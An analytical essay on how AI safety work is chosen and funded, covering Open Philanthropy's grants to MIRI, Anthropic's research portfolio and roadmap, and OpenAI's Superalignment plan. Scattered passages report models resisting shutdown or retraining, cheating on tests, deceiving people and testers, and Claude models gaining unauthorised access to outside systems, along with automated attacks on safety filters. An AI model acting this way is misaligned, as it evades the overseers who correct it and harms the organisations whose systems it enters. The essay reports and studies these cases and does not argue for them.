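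The technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. Two advisers and one or two outside reviewers read each of the four papers. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the remaining result, logical induction, and wanted it kept confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the funder's programme officer for AI risk, heard it presented and reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

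Open Philanthropy asked separately about the research's technical quality and its relevance to AI risk. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explained the plan to Soares in an email. Outside experts would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved understanding of reasoning with limited computation. They would not judge whether the results reduced AI risk. The advisers would say how much progress the papers made on MIRI's own agenda and, separately, how much it would help with AI risk to have more results like these.

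The forms in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) asked advisers whether the obstacle MIRI described was real and, separately, how much the paper would help if it was. An adviser who thought MIRI was working on the wrong problem could therefore still give it credit for good work on that problem.

### What the reviewers found

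Reviewers generally found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student would produce in one to three years.

Opinions of individual papers varied widely. The outside reviewer of the self-reference paper estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One reviewer of another paper, on predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish, thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two.

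The advisers generally did not think solving the problems in the agenda would be crucial for reducing AI risk. They agreed strongly that solving them was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI (AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) within 20 years. One adviser expected developers to build systems "trained to reason well but whose reliability is ultimately an empirical question". Another preferred research such as a recent correction to Q-learning, a popular training method that systematically overestimates how good a situation is. A similar fault could make a reasoning system overconfident.

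Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. It called the judgement about potential "particularly tentative". That caution was justified, because Open Philanthropy already suspected that safety research works best alongside cutting-edge machine learning, as did its advisers. Their doubts about the relevance of MIRI's work were therefore partly a disagreement about method, in which the outside reviewers had no say.

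### What Soares predicted

Beckstead had asked Soares to predict the reviews before anyone wrote them. The table compares Soares's probabilities for the outside reviews with the published results:

| Subject of the paper | "Bad" | "Meh" | "Good" | What outside reviewers wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reference in a proof-checking program | 25% | 65% | 10% | An important milestone, exceptionally well written |
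| Probabilities that respect logical relations | 20% | 60% | 20% | One did not find it particularly interesting; the other was not extremely impressed |
| Predicting very long computations | 35% | 57% | 8% | One thought it added very little; the other found problems in the proofs |

Soares correctly predicted that the two papers on logical uncertainty would get a cool reception and that reviewers would complain that MIRI had ignored standard simplifications. The self-reference paper was received better than his forecasts suggested. He had also said that it would be surprising if anyone called the result about long computations incorrect. After a reviewer found problems in its proofs, Soares admitted that they were "a bit lax", and a co-author, Jessica Taylor, published clarifications.

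MIRI had argued that, without much more discussion, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not its research had made real progress. If so, the poor reviews were weak evidence against MIRI, but a funder also had little evidence in its favour beyond the confidence of MIRI's own staff.

Soares attributed the reception of the two logical uncertainty papers to reviewers grading each one separately, which made it easy to miss how the papers were related. One method respected logical relations, so the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims never added up to more than 1. The other learned from patterns, so after seeing enough digits of pi it would assign equal probabilities to a distant digit being 5 or 3. The obvious ways of doing these two things turned out to be incompatible, and trying to combine them led to logical induction. One adviser did notice that this conflict might be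 more interesting than the paper.

Soares agreed that work like the Q-learning correction was worthwhile, but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. Soares thought two other disagreements were larger. MIRI was more pessimistic about aligning a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people built first.

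### Why MIRI received $500,000

Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year. With $1.5 million a year, MIRI could have hired four to six more researchers and stopped making fundraising a priority.

Open Philanthropy set the grant at $500,000 partly because its assessment of MIRI's research might be wrong. Christiano had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. The research was also less likely than most to attract other funding, so if it was valuable, the grant would make a difference. Open Philanthropy also hoped to bring more researchers into the field and wanted some of them to study how standard methods might fail. It credited MIRI with writing about alignment in depth as early as 2001, when few others did. A smaller part of the grant paid for the time that MIRI's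 senior staff had spent on the review.

Besides its concerns about the papers, Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, and it worried that MIRI's staff had little experience of machine learning. It also treated the size of the grant as a signal, choosing an amount similar to what it expected to give good academic groups. The $500,000 grant therefore reflected Open Philanthropy's opinion of the research, its uncertainty, and MIRI's influence on the field.

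### Dewey's case against "highly reliable agent design"

In 2017 Dewey published a fuller analysis as a personal view. It covered "highly reliable agent design", the attempt within agent foundations to describe good reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles.

As Dewey reconstructed it, MIRI's argument was that developers should work out a satisfying account of how a highly capable AI system should reason before they design one. Without that account, they would make many mistakes in the design, even minor mistakes could be catastrophic, and people might be unable to intervene once the system became capable enough. Dewey found this most persuasive as an argument for basic science, which has often uncovered important truths that nobody could have predicted.

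Soares largely accepted this summary but changed the point about minor mistakes. The concern was early design choices that look small but later make a system extremely hard to align. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that choice still causes security flaws. Soares did not think every serious flaw would cause a catastrophe. He thought a careful team would more likely fail to build advanced AI at all, or see that its system was misaligned but be unable to fix it.

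#### Would the theory apply to real systems?

Dewey knew of no case where a complete theory of this kind had helped anyone design an AI system or fix a problem in one. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no computer can run, had inspired some researchers but did not seem to apply to real systems. Developers would have to approximate any such theory, and the approximation might require too many resources or lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

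Soares replied that AIXI mostly combined ideas the field already had. He said better comparisons were Claude Shannon's theory of information and Bayesian probability, which machine learning researchers use to justify their methods. These examples show that basic theory can help engineers, but not that MIRI had found such a theory.

#### Why did so few AI researchers support it?

Dewey would have expected a very promising agenda to win more support from AI researchers. MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unusual style, which might explain some of the indifference. Dewey thought something similar had happened to MIRI's decision theory, which most philosophers had not taken up, although a few who had studied it seriously rated it highly. But AI researchers had taken an interest in other problems that MIRI raised, including corrigibility, and the 2016 reviewers had generally described MIRI's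 papers accurately. Dewey therefore treated the lack of enthusiasm as evidence about the research.

After the 2016 review, Soares blamed poor communication and accepted much of the responsibility for it. One critic found this explanation worrying in itself, because a group that could not convince someone with Dewey's background after 100 hours of study would struggle to convince the wider field.

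#### Was there a better alternative?

Because of these doubts about applicability and support, Dewey estimated a roughly 20 percent chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help, assuming researchers did little other alignment work. Dewey then considered a competing approach, in which AI systems learn to reason from people. Trainers would give a system examples of human reasoning, or approve and reject steps in its own reasoning. Christiano had argued that such a system would not need to understand people perfectly. Even a vague understanding would include the facts that people don't want to be killed and do want to be consulted, and the system could correct its other mistakes by consulting them.

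Dewey was about 75 percent confident that this kind of research was more promising than MIRI's, and lowered the estimate for MIRI's theory to around 10 percent. Soares thought a way of directing a system's reasoning would be particularly difficult to improvise late in the system's development.

A 10 percent chance of significantly helping to prevent a catastrophe is still worth some money, especially when other funders are likely to neglect the work. Dewey wanted to support MIRI at roughly its existing size and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

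### The 2017 renewal and later grants

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy increased its support anyway, recommending $3.75 million over three years with the aim of covering about half of MIRI's budget. It had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher whom others in the field considered outstanding. Until then it had found no researcher of that standing who was interested in safety and as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like an unusual endorsement.

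One expert's enthusiasm is weak evidence that a theory will help control AI, particularly if a funder has been looking for such an expert. Open Philanthropy's advisers still left it sceptical, and it had become more confident only that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Timing also mattered, because logical induction was the one result that outside experts had been unable to examine in 2016. A critic of MIRI had bet $1,000 at even odds that the next review would not be more favourable, but lost, and the money went to MIRI.

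In 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended another $2,652,500 over two years. A two-year grant of $7,703,750 followed in 2020, and MIRI (2020) expected this and the rest of the 2019 grant to cover about 60 percent of its budget for 2020 and 2021. The four grants came to about $14.6 million. A committee set the last two amounts by combining its members' judgements. For the 2020 grant, Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) added only that Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as before. Open Philanthropy had published less of its reasoning as the grants grew, and by then MIRI was keeping most of its new research private.

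### What later events settle

The 20-year period the advisers had in mind runs until 2036, but advanced AI has already arrived through deep learning. Developers rely on testing to judge it, much as one adviser expected. MIRI hoped to steer the field towards a more principled kind of AI but has so far failed, and it stopped treating technical research as its main focus around 2022.

In 2016, Soares and the advisers agreed that developers would probably lack the understanding MIRI wanted, but disagreed about how dangerous that would be. The existence of powerful neural networks does not show who was right, or whether people can align such systems without that understanding.

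The alternative Dewey favoured has proved usable, since companies train models on human writing and judgements, but it has not proved sufficient. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy wrote that developers had so far failed to build models that reliably follow their safety specifications. It expected many current methods to break down once AI could completely outsmart people, and wanted research towards "a more principled theory of the behavior of our AI systems". This is close to MIRI's diagnosis, although Open Philanthropy mainly wanted theories of trained networks rather than of ideal agents.

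Dewey also expected that if a lack of theory exposed developers to many unforeseen problems, some informative failures would appear first in weaker systems, though he accepted that others might appear only in much more capable ones. By 2025 researchers had seen models act strategically to avoid being switched off or retrained, so at least some warning signs came early. The 10 percent estimate is harder to check because it concerned a mature theory, which MIRI never completed.

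### How the funder chooses technical work now

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Before the change, its call for technical proposals listed 21 research areas and planned to spend about $40 million over five months, with more available if enough applications were good. It marked eight areas as favourites:

| Group of areas | Areas | Favourites | What the favourites included |
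|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | testing whether AI systems could collude to escape oversight |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | models that pretend to be aligned during training |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | practical uses of interpretability |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | estimating the chance of very rare misbehaviour |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | – |

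The call set a high bar for three areas: AI designs that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks, and entirely new plans for aligning superintelligence. An agenda like MIRI's in 2016 would probably have fallen into one of the last two, although being unusual had counted in MIRI's favour then. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew and was not a ranking of the most important research.

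Proposals had to help with at least one of two dangers: that AI agents of roughly human ability might develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users, or that safety methods might stop working on superintelligent systems. Applicants began with a 300-word summary, and the funder invited the strongest to submit full plans. Grants typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* lists more general criteria for a parallel call for policy work: theory of change, track record, strategic judgement, risks, cost-effectiveness and scale.

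Staff also look for projects that nobody has proposed. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, written for an AI safety fellowship, describes junior grantmakers who assess how important, neglected and tractable possible projects are, interview outside experts, pitch neglected work to potential grantees and help draft future calls. The nearest 2026 counterpart to the 2025 call is Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched to encourage more ambitious new AI safety initiatives.

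### Dependence on one funder

Coefficient Giving's choices matter more as its spending grows. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

Other funders are growing too. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) reports that the running total on the website of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. At that pace Longview would direct about $354 million in a year, roughly a third of Coefficient Giving's expected figure. Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 million to $40 million. Schmidt Sciences offered technical researchers grants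 that could reach $5 million or more in *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026).

A large funder can afford careful reviews like the one in 2016, and smaller donors can use its published reasoning. But work that it overlooks tends to be neglected across the field, since a group it rejects may struggle to find as much money elsewhere. Its changes of plan also have wide effects. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving decided to wind down its Forecasting Fund while it was still assessing proposals, and it warned applicants in its *Request for Proposals* that it would probably support fewer projects than it had announced.

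A grant can also influence other donors. Late in MIRI's 2016 fundraiser, Soares worried that donors were holding back because they expected Open Philanthropy to pay, or because they took its modest grant as advice to give less. The fundraiser ended about $160,000 short of its $750,000 target, but donations in November and December made up the difference, so any effect was limited.

More donors do not necessarily mean more independent sources of money. Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before, but its main backer is still Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that Moskovitz gave $10 million soon after its December fundraiser, more than five times what the campaign's roughly 350 donors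 had given in total. An anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million. These donations and the fundraiser roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, and most of the new money came from the same fortune that funds Good Ventures.

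## Anthropic's portfolio of safety research

Anthropic has tried to hedge within a single company, whereas a funder can hedge by paying groups that disagree with one another. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explained the strategy about two years after the company was founded, when it had just begun releasing its Claude models.

Several of Anthropic's founders had shown that AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power, and most of the staff expected rapid progress to continue. The company put the chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years at more than 10 percent. It compared the alignment problem to chess, saying that people who supervise a system much more capable than themselves will be like a novice who struggles to spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

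### Why Anthropic builds frontier models

MIRI had started with theory because nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. Anthropic saw the same uncertainty as a reason to run experiments, since there were too many possible systems and failures to explore by thought alone. AI researchers who relied on theory had been wrong before. They had long thought that neural networks might get stuck at poor solutions during training, and they had not foreseen that small changes to an input could fool a trained network.

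Anthropic gave four reasons for running experiments on frontier models, the most capable ones in existence, even though experiments can be done on less capable models. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge it. Researchers also need to learn how a method's performance changes as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require experiments on them. Buying access to another company's model would not be enough, because interpretability and retraining require control of the model itself.

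These reasons support working close to the frontier, but a model slightly behind the best would be good enough for most of the experiments. In the online discussion of the document, one commenter said an employee had told them that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front without leading, to avoid speeding up the race. The company had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for research instead of releasing it.

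By 2026 Anthropic was making a different argument. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a company can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this "race to the top" works far better from the frontier (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei said this had been the strategy for many years, though the 2023 document relied mainly on the need for research access. Under the newer argument, Anthropic no longer has a reason to stay slightly behind its competitors, because it aims to influence them.

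### The three scenarios

Anthropic did not claim to know how hard alignment is, and described three possibilities.

In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Another is Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, so less human feedback is needed. The main remaining dangers are misuse, mass automation and shifts in power between countries. Anthropic said its safety work would then matter less and that it might turn to helping policymakers.

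In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic expected to do the most good in this scenario, by finding safe ways to train powerful systems and spreading those methods to other developers.

In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would then collect evidence that safety methods cannot prevent disaster and "sound the alarm". If controlling such a system were only close to impossible, Anthropic might instead call for a halt to AI development while researchers worked on the problem.

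The portfolio included several other kinds of research. Scalable oversight means using AI to help people supervise systems whose work they could not check alone. In process-oriented learning, trainers reward a model for steps that people understand and approve of, instead of rewarding it for reaching the right result by any means. Mechanistic interpretability tries to turn a trained network into something like a program that people can read. The table shows what each kind of research could contribute:

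| Research | Optimistic | Intermediate | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and Constitutional AI | Largely sufficient | A base for better methods | Failure would be a warning |
| Scalable oversight and process-oriented learning | Less necessary | A main hope for training safe systems | Failure would be a warning |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Helps confirm that models are safe | Perhaps the best bet in harder cases | Could expose models that only seem safe |
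| Tests for dangerous behaviour | Help confirm that models are safe | Show what needs fixing | Provide evidence for a halt |
| Societal impacts | Addresses the main remaining risks | Helps limit disruption | Little help with control |

Anthropic called interpretability "a big, risky bet". It made the bet because a model that passes very hard tests might be safe, or might have learned to deceive its testers. Anthropic thought telling these two cases apart would be "merely very difficult" with interpretability and nearly impossible without it.

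### Alignment capabilities and alignment science

Anthropic divided its research into three types. Capabilities research, which the company mostly kept private, makes models better at tasks in general. Alignment capabilities research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science investigates whether those methods have worked and whether they would still work on stronger models. The second and third types resemble the defending and attacking teams in a security exercise.

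People in the field disagreed about whether alignment capabilities research counted as safety work. RLHF made models more useful to customers, so companies had a commercial reason to develop it. Anthropic replied that Constitutional AI and its later work on debate would have been impossible without RLHF. It also said that better-behaved models could help with alignment research, and that other developers would invest more in safety if they saw that it improved their products.

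The history supports the claim about later methods, but it doesn't show that safety researchers had to develop RLHF themselves. If a company would soon have done the same work for profit, the researchers gained little by doing it first. The argument about incentives can also count against developing RLHF, since a method that makes models more valuable attracts money to the AI race.

One commenter noticed a tension between Anthropic's publication of research on alignment capabilities and its earlier decision to hold back Claude, which owed much of its usefulness to that kind of training. Alignment science can also have side effects. A Stanford laboratory had just published a design meant to rival the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and credited interpretability research with inspiring it. An Anthropic researcher replied that the company does not assume that research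 in any field is safe to publish, weighs each release separately, and has a formal review for difficult cases.

### Whether the bets are independent

The 2023 document gave no probabilities for the three scenarios. When a reader asked for them, a researcher at Anthropic declined to give an official estimate but said the staff's views averaged out to something like "a uniform prior over possibilities", with little evidence either way. The researcher called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying" and said nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without compelling evidence against it.

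The researcher also said that Anthropic's research then focused more on the easier scenarios, because progress there took fewer resources. A colleague described the approach as trying the dumbest solution first (prompting), then the second dumbest (fine-tuning), and so on. This would also help in the pessimistic scenario, since nobody can study how simple methods fail until those methods exist.

Another commenter argued that the bets conflict because all of Anthropic's research depends on building frontier models, which is fairly harmless if alignment is easy and very dangerous if it is almost impossible. The commenter cited Anthropic's finding that models could hardly add three-digit numbers until a slight increase in size raised their accuracy to 80 percent. If nobody can predict when a harmless skill will appear, a dangerous one could also appear without warning. The commenter wanted Anthropic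 to stop building larger models until it could explain how new abilities had emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The commenter also complained that a uniform prior over the scenarios allowed the company to answer any objection by appealing to a different scenario.

Whether Anthropic reduces the overall risk of catastrophe depends on how likely each scenario is, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose its research cuts the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points in the intermediate scenario, while its part in the race adds 10 points in the pessimistic one and makes no difference in the optimistic one. If the three scenarios are equally likely, the benefit and the harm cancel out. If the intermediate scenario has a 50 percent chance and the pessimistic one 20 percent, the company reduces the overall risk by 3 points, but if those two probabilities are swapped, it increases the risk by 3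 points.

The effect on the race is also hard to estimate. One participant thought there was about a 30 percent chance that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Another answered that releasing ChatGPT was OpenAI's own decision, and that Anthropic deserved credit for waiting. Others worried about who ends up building frontier models. If several groups each estimate the difficulty of alignment with some error, those that err towards optimism will be the most willing to go ahead.

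Anthropic replied that even sudden jumps had usually taken a roughly tenfold increase in computing power, though it did not rule out faster ones. The uniform prior is a fair reason to study several kinds of problem, but it does little to justify building the models. To justify that, Anthropic needs to show that its presence at the frontier does more good than harm.

The plan for the pessimistic scenario has also become weaker in one respect. *Core views* promised that Anthropic would publicly commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if they met safety standards. Anthropic (2023) made such commitments that September in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The third version of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, abandoned the commitments to slow or stop unilaterally, according to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces. Amodei defended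 the change as necessary for flexibility and listed costly steps the company had taken for safety, including supporting California's AI safety law SB 53 and strictly filtering against biological misuse.

These actions show that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but stopping development would cost it far more than any of them. In October 2026 it filed its S-1, the document a company gives US regulators before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) took the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. If so, Anthropic could still warn others in the pessimistic scenario, but it would keep developing AI unless others agreed to stop.

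### The case for and against working inside an AI company

Joe Carlsmith led a team at Open Philanthropy that investigated how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith explained his decision to join Anthropic and help design Claude's character and the written principles behind it.

Carlsmith accepted much of the critics' case. In the essay, he put the chance that the technology would destroy humanity's future at a double-digit percentage and concluded that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He thought the best available plan was to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem, and that a wiser world would not allow any company to try building it.

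The case for joining was that a frontier company can do some useful things more easily than anyone else. It can run alignment research on the strongest models and publish the results, demonstrate dangerous behaviour, set an example of good practice and support regulation. Carlsmith guessed that these benefits outweighed the harm of Anthropic's contribution to the race, but was less sure than one would like. Even if the company did more harm than good, an individual employee's work could still be worthwhile. Carlsmith was wary, though, of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business.

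Carlsmith supported restraining AI development but pointed out that most forms of restraint give people more time for technical research, which somebody still has to do. A company can also help by publishing evidence of danger. Some people think that anyone worried about AI should try to restrain its development, preferably from outside the companies. One reader was unconvinced by Carlsmith's argument and thought Carlsmith could achieve more by lobbying for a treaty.

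Carlsmith had a weaker answer to the worry that too many safety researchers already work at Anthropic. Concentrating them there encourages groupthink, makes people reluctant to criticise the company and leaves other organisations short of staff. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real problem but joined anyway, because the particular job was a better fit there than anywhere else. This argument from comparative advantage will not hold for every safety researcher who gets an offer.

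In the comments, one reader argued that a person who might have to judge whether Claude is safe should not own shares that would lose value if it were not. Carlsmith agreed that this was a conflict of interest but planned to accept the shares for now and reconsider later, citing donations, personal security and family. An employee said that the shares hardly affected their decisions and that their social environment and the status of the job were larger sources of bias. Another reader replied that people do not notice everything that influences them.

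Carlsmith thought that Anthropic might one day have to leave the race unilaterally, and wished he were more confident that it would. Holden Karnofsky, who also works there, has said that he personally would stop if an AI system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he could not tell whether it wanted to, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade governments and competitors or just make them laugh. He did not think anyone could set a threshold in advance. That may be realistic, but it means outsiders cannot check whether the company has passed the point at which it should stop.

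### The research teams in 2026

Anthropic's present teams follow the 2023 plan fairly closely, with more attention to the effects of AI on society. Interpretability has its own team. The alignment team both develops methods for training Claude and tests how Claude behaves, so alignment capabilities and alignment science now share a team. This makes it easier to use test results in training, but it also means the people looking for flaws work closely with the people whose methods they test.

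Red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, was one method among many in 2023. Anthropic now has a Frontier Red Team that investigates the limits of what models can do. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a team that studies how AI affects people, partly through a survey in which nearly 81,000 users described their hopes and fears. An economics team tracks effects on jobs and businesses. In 2026 Anthropic put these three teams into a new Anthropic Institute under Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

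*Core views* contained almost nothing about the company's policy team because the document was already long, according to Clark, who led the team then. The team was briefing policymakers on how AI systems improve with scale and working with the US standards agency NIST on better ways to measure the systems' safety. Public policy is now a separate, growing department responsible for export controls, infrastructure and energy prices as well as model safety.

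Research on economics and societal impacts would matter most in the optimistic scenario, but its growth does not prove that Anthropic thinks it is in that scenario. In its 2023 document, Anthropic treated social disruption as dangerous in itself and as something that could make careful AI development harder.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Since February 2026 Anthropic has published a list of safety goals with target dates. It hopes that public deadlines will force its departments to coordinate and that other developers will publish their own. Anthropic's *Previous goals* preserves the original wording, and often how confident the company was of success, so readers can check the results against what it set out to do. These were the results by 19 October:

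| Goal | Original target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Policy proposals for managing AI risk | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met on 8 July |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
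| Automated search for ways past safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Met 6 October |
| Automated investigation of cyberattacks | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Central monitoring of AI development | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Still open; expanded in October |

The clearest result comes from the search for ways past safeguards. Anthropic compared an automated system with outsiders who had competed for rewards by trying to bypass its biological weapons filters. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 and tied in one. It took one or two days, while the human competitions had run for weeks or months. Anthropic judged the system's success itself, but it had set the standard of comparison eight months earlier.

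One of the security projects explored what it would cost to run the company's main work on isolated networks. In May Anthropic moved the deadline for a first analysis from 15 May to 30 September to free staff for more immediate security improvements. It later said it had "broadly achieved" the goal, though it had mostly left out the physical security controls in the original plan.

The alignment goal concerned Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public description of the character and principles it wants Claude to have. The company promised to keep the public version up to date, check a sample of its training material for conflicts with the constitution, and use interpretability in its assessments of Claude. It also planned to test those assessments thoroughly on models it had deliberately misaligned.

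Anthropic reported that it had kept the constitution up to date and that all its recent safety reports on new models included evidence from interpretability. It tested the assessments on misaligned models less than it had intended. The check of training material found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped doing it routinely. Anthropic then retired the whole goal while it considered which goals would be most useful for alignment.

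Stopping an unproductive check is reasonable. But Anthropic's roadmap had only one goal under alignment in May, and since October its only dated alignment commitment has been to publish changes to the constitution within 90 days of using a model trained on them. The lack of dated goals may be partly because dates suit security projects better than open research problems, but the roadmap now does little to help outsiders judge progress on the problem that *Core views* was mostly about.

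In October Anthropic added two policy goals to its roadmap. The first is to propose, by 15 December, how governments could support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. The second is to publish, by 15 January 2027, either options for controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to. This second goal is the closest the roadmap comes to a plan for the pessimistic scenario.

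### Which scenario Anthropic thinks it is in

Anthropic has not publicly said which scenario it now thinks most likely. Two of its senior researchers have given their own views, both roughly in the intermediate range.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team, adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) from an internal document. Hubinger thought current models were "pretty well aligned" but that the remaining problem could be as hard as the Apollo programme or, less likely, close to impossible. People could still read what models did and spot bad behaviour, and the hard version of the problem would begin when they no longer could. Hubinger worried most about training models on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because these tasks reward gathering money and influence. In early 2024 Hubinger had estimated a 20 to 25 percent chance that such training would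 be catastrophic, but by late 2025 developers had done too little of it to test the prediction.

Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) is more hopeful. Leike had been nervous in early 2025, when several companies' models cheated on tests or deceived people. Claude then improved markedly within six months on automated tests in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving. Simple changes to training had cut one kind of harmful behaviour to almost zero. Leike had never been so optimistic, but thought researchers were still working "on easy mode" and had made little progress on tasks where good work is hard to recognise.

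Better behaviour is weak evidence for the optimistic scenario. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until AI became very powerful. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the three scenarios began as equally likely, and today's good behaviour had a 90 percent chance of occurring in the optimistic scenario and an 80 percent chance in each of the others. Seeing that behaviour would raise the probability of the optimistic scenario only from 33 to 36 percent.

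Some evidence from 2026 is less reassuring. The alignment team has investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned investors of possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list almost every conceivable danger in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played down the danger in the filing and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

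In its roadmap, Anthropic describes the current risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models as "very low (though not negligible)". It also thinks its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The systems that would test the pessimistic scenario may therefore arrive before researchers can use interpretability to tell reliably whether a well-behaved model is safe.

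## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the plan to automate alignment research

In July 2023, a few months after Anthropic published its portfolio, its competitor OpenAI formed a team with the single goal of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use it to align superintelligence. The team had until July 2027 to solve the core technical problems, and OpenAI dedicated 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to the effort over those four years.

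Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI's earlier alignment research aimed to train AI systems with human feedback, train them to help people evaluate other systems, and train them to do alignment research. Most of the old alignment team joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), and automating the research became the main aim.

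OpenAI said in advance that the team would succeed only if its evidence and arguments convinced machine learning researchers and the safety community that it had solved the problem. The standard was demanding and useful because the company could not meet it just by being satisfied with its own work.

### Why automate the research?

The argument starts with a weakness of RLHF, which works only while people can tell a model's good answers from its bad ones. If a superhuman system writes a million lines of complicated code, people can't tell whether the code is safe to run. Training on their ratings may teach the system to write code that merely looks safe.

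OpenAI planned to automate alignment research because it thought superintelligence might arrive within the decade, and the field had few researchers to look for a better method themselves. OpenAI could run as many copies of an automated researcher as its chips allowed, so computing power could make up for the shortage of people and time.

Automation also makes the first task easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. The team would start with a system about as capable as its own members, and they could still follow its work. That system would help align a somewhat more capable one, which would help with the next.

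The plan depends on people being able to check the first system's work. An automated researcher might overlook a flaw in the training method it proposes, or it might have goals of its own and hide the flaw. Either way, its successor would inherit the problem, which would be harder for people to notice at each later step. Checking alignment research therefore has to be much easier than doing it. A computer can check a mathematical proof, and tests catch many errors in programs, but no test available today can confirm that a training method will work on a system that doesn't exist yet.

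OpenAI, like Anthropic, planned to have AI systems help people check models' work. It would also study how models generalise from tasks people can check to tasks people can't. The team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside a model, and would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

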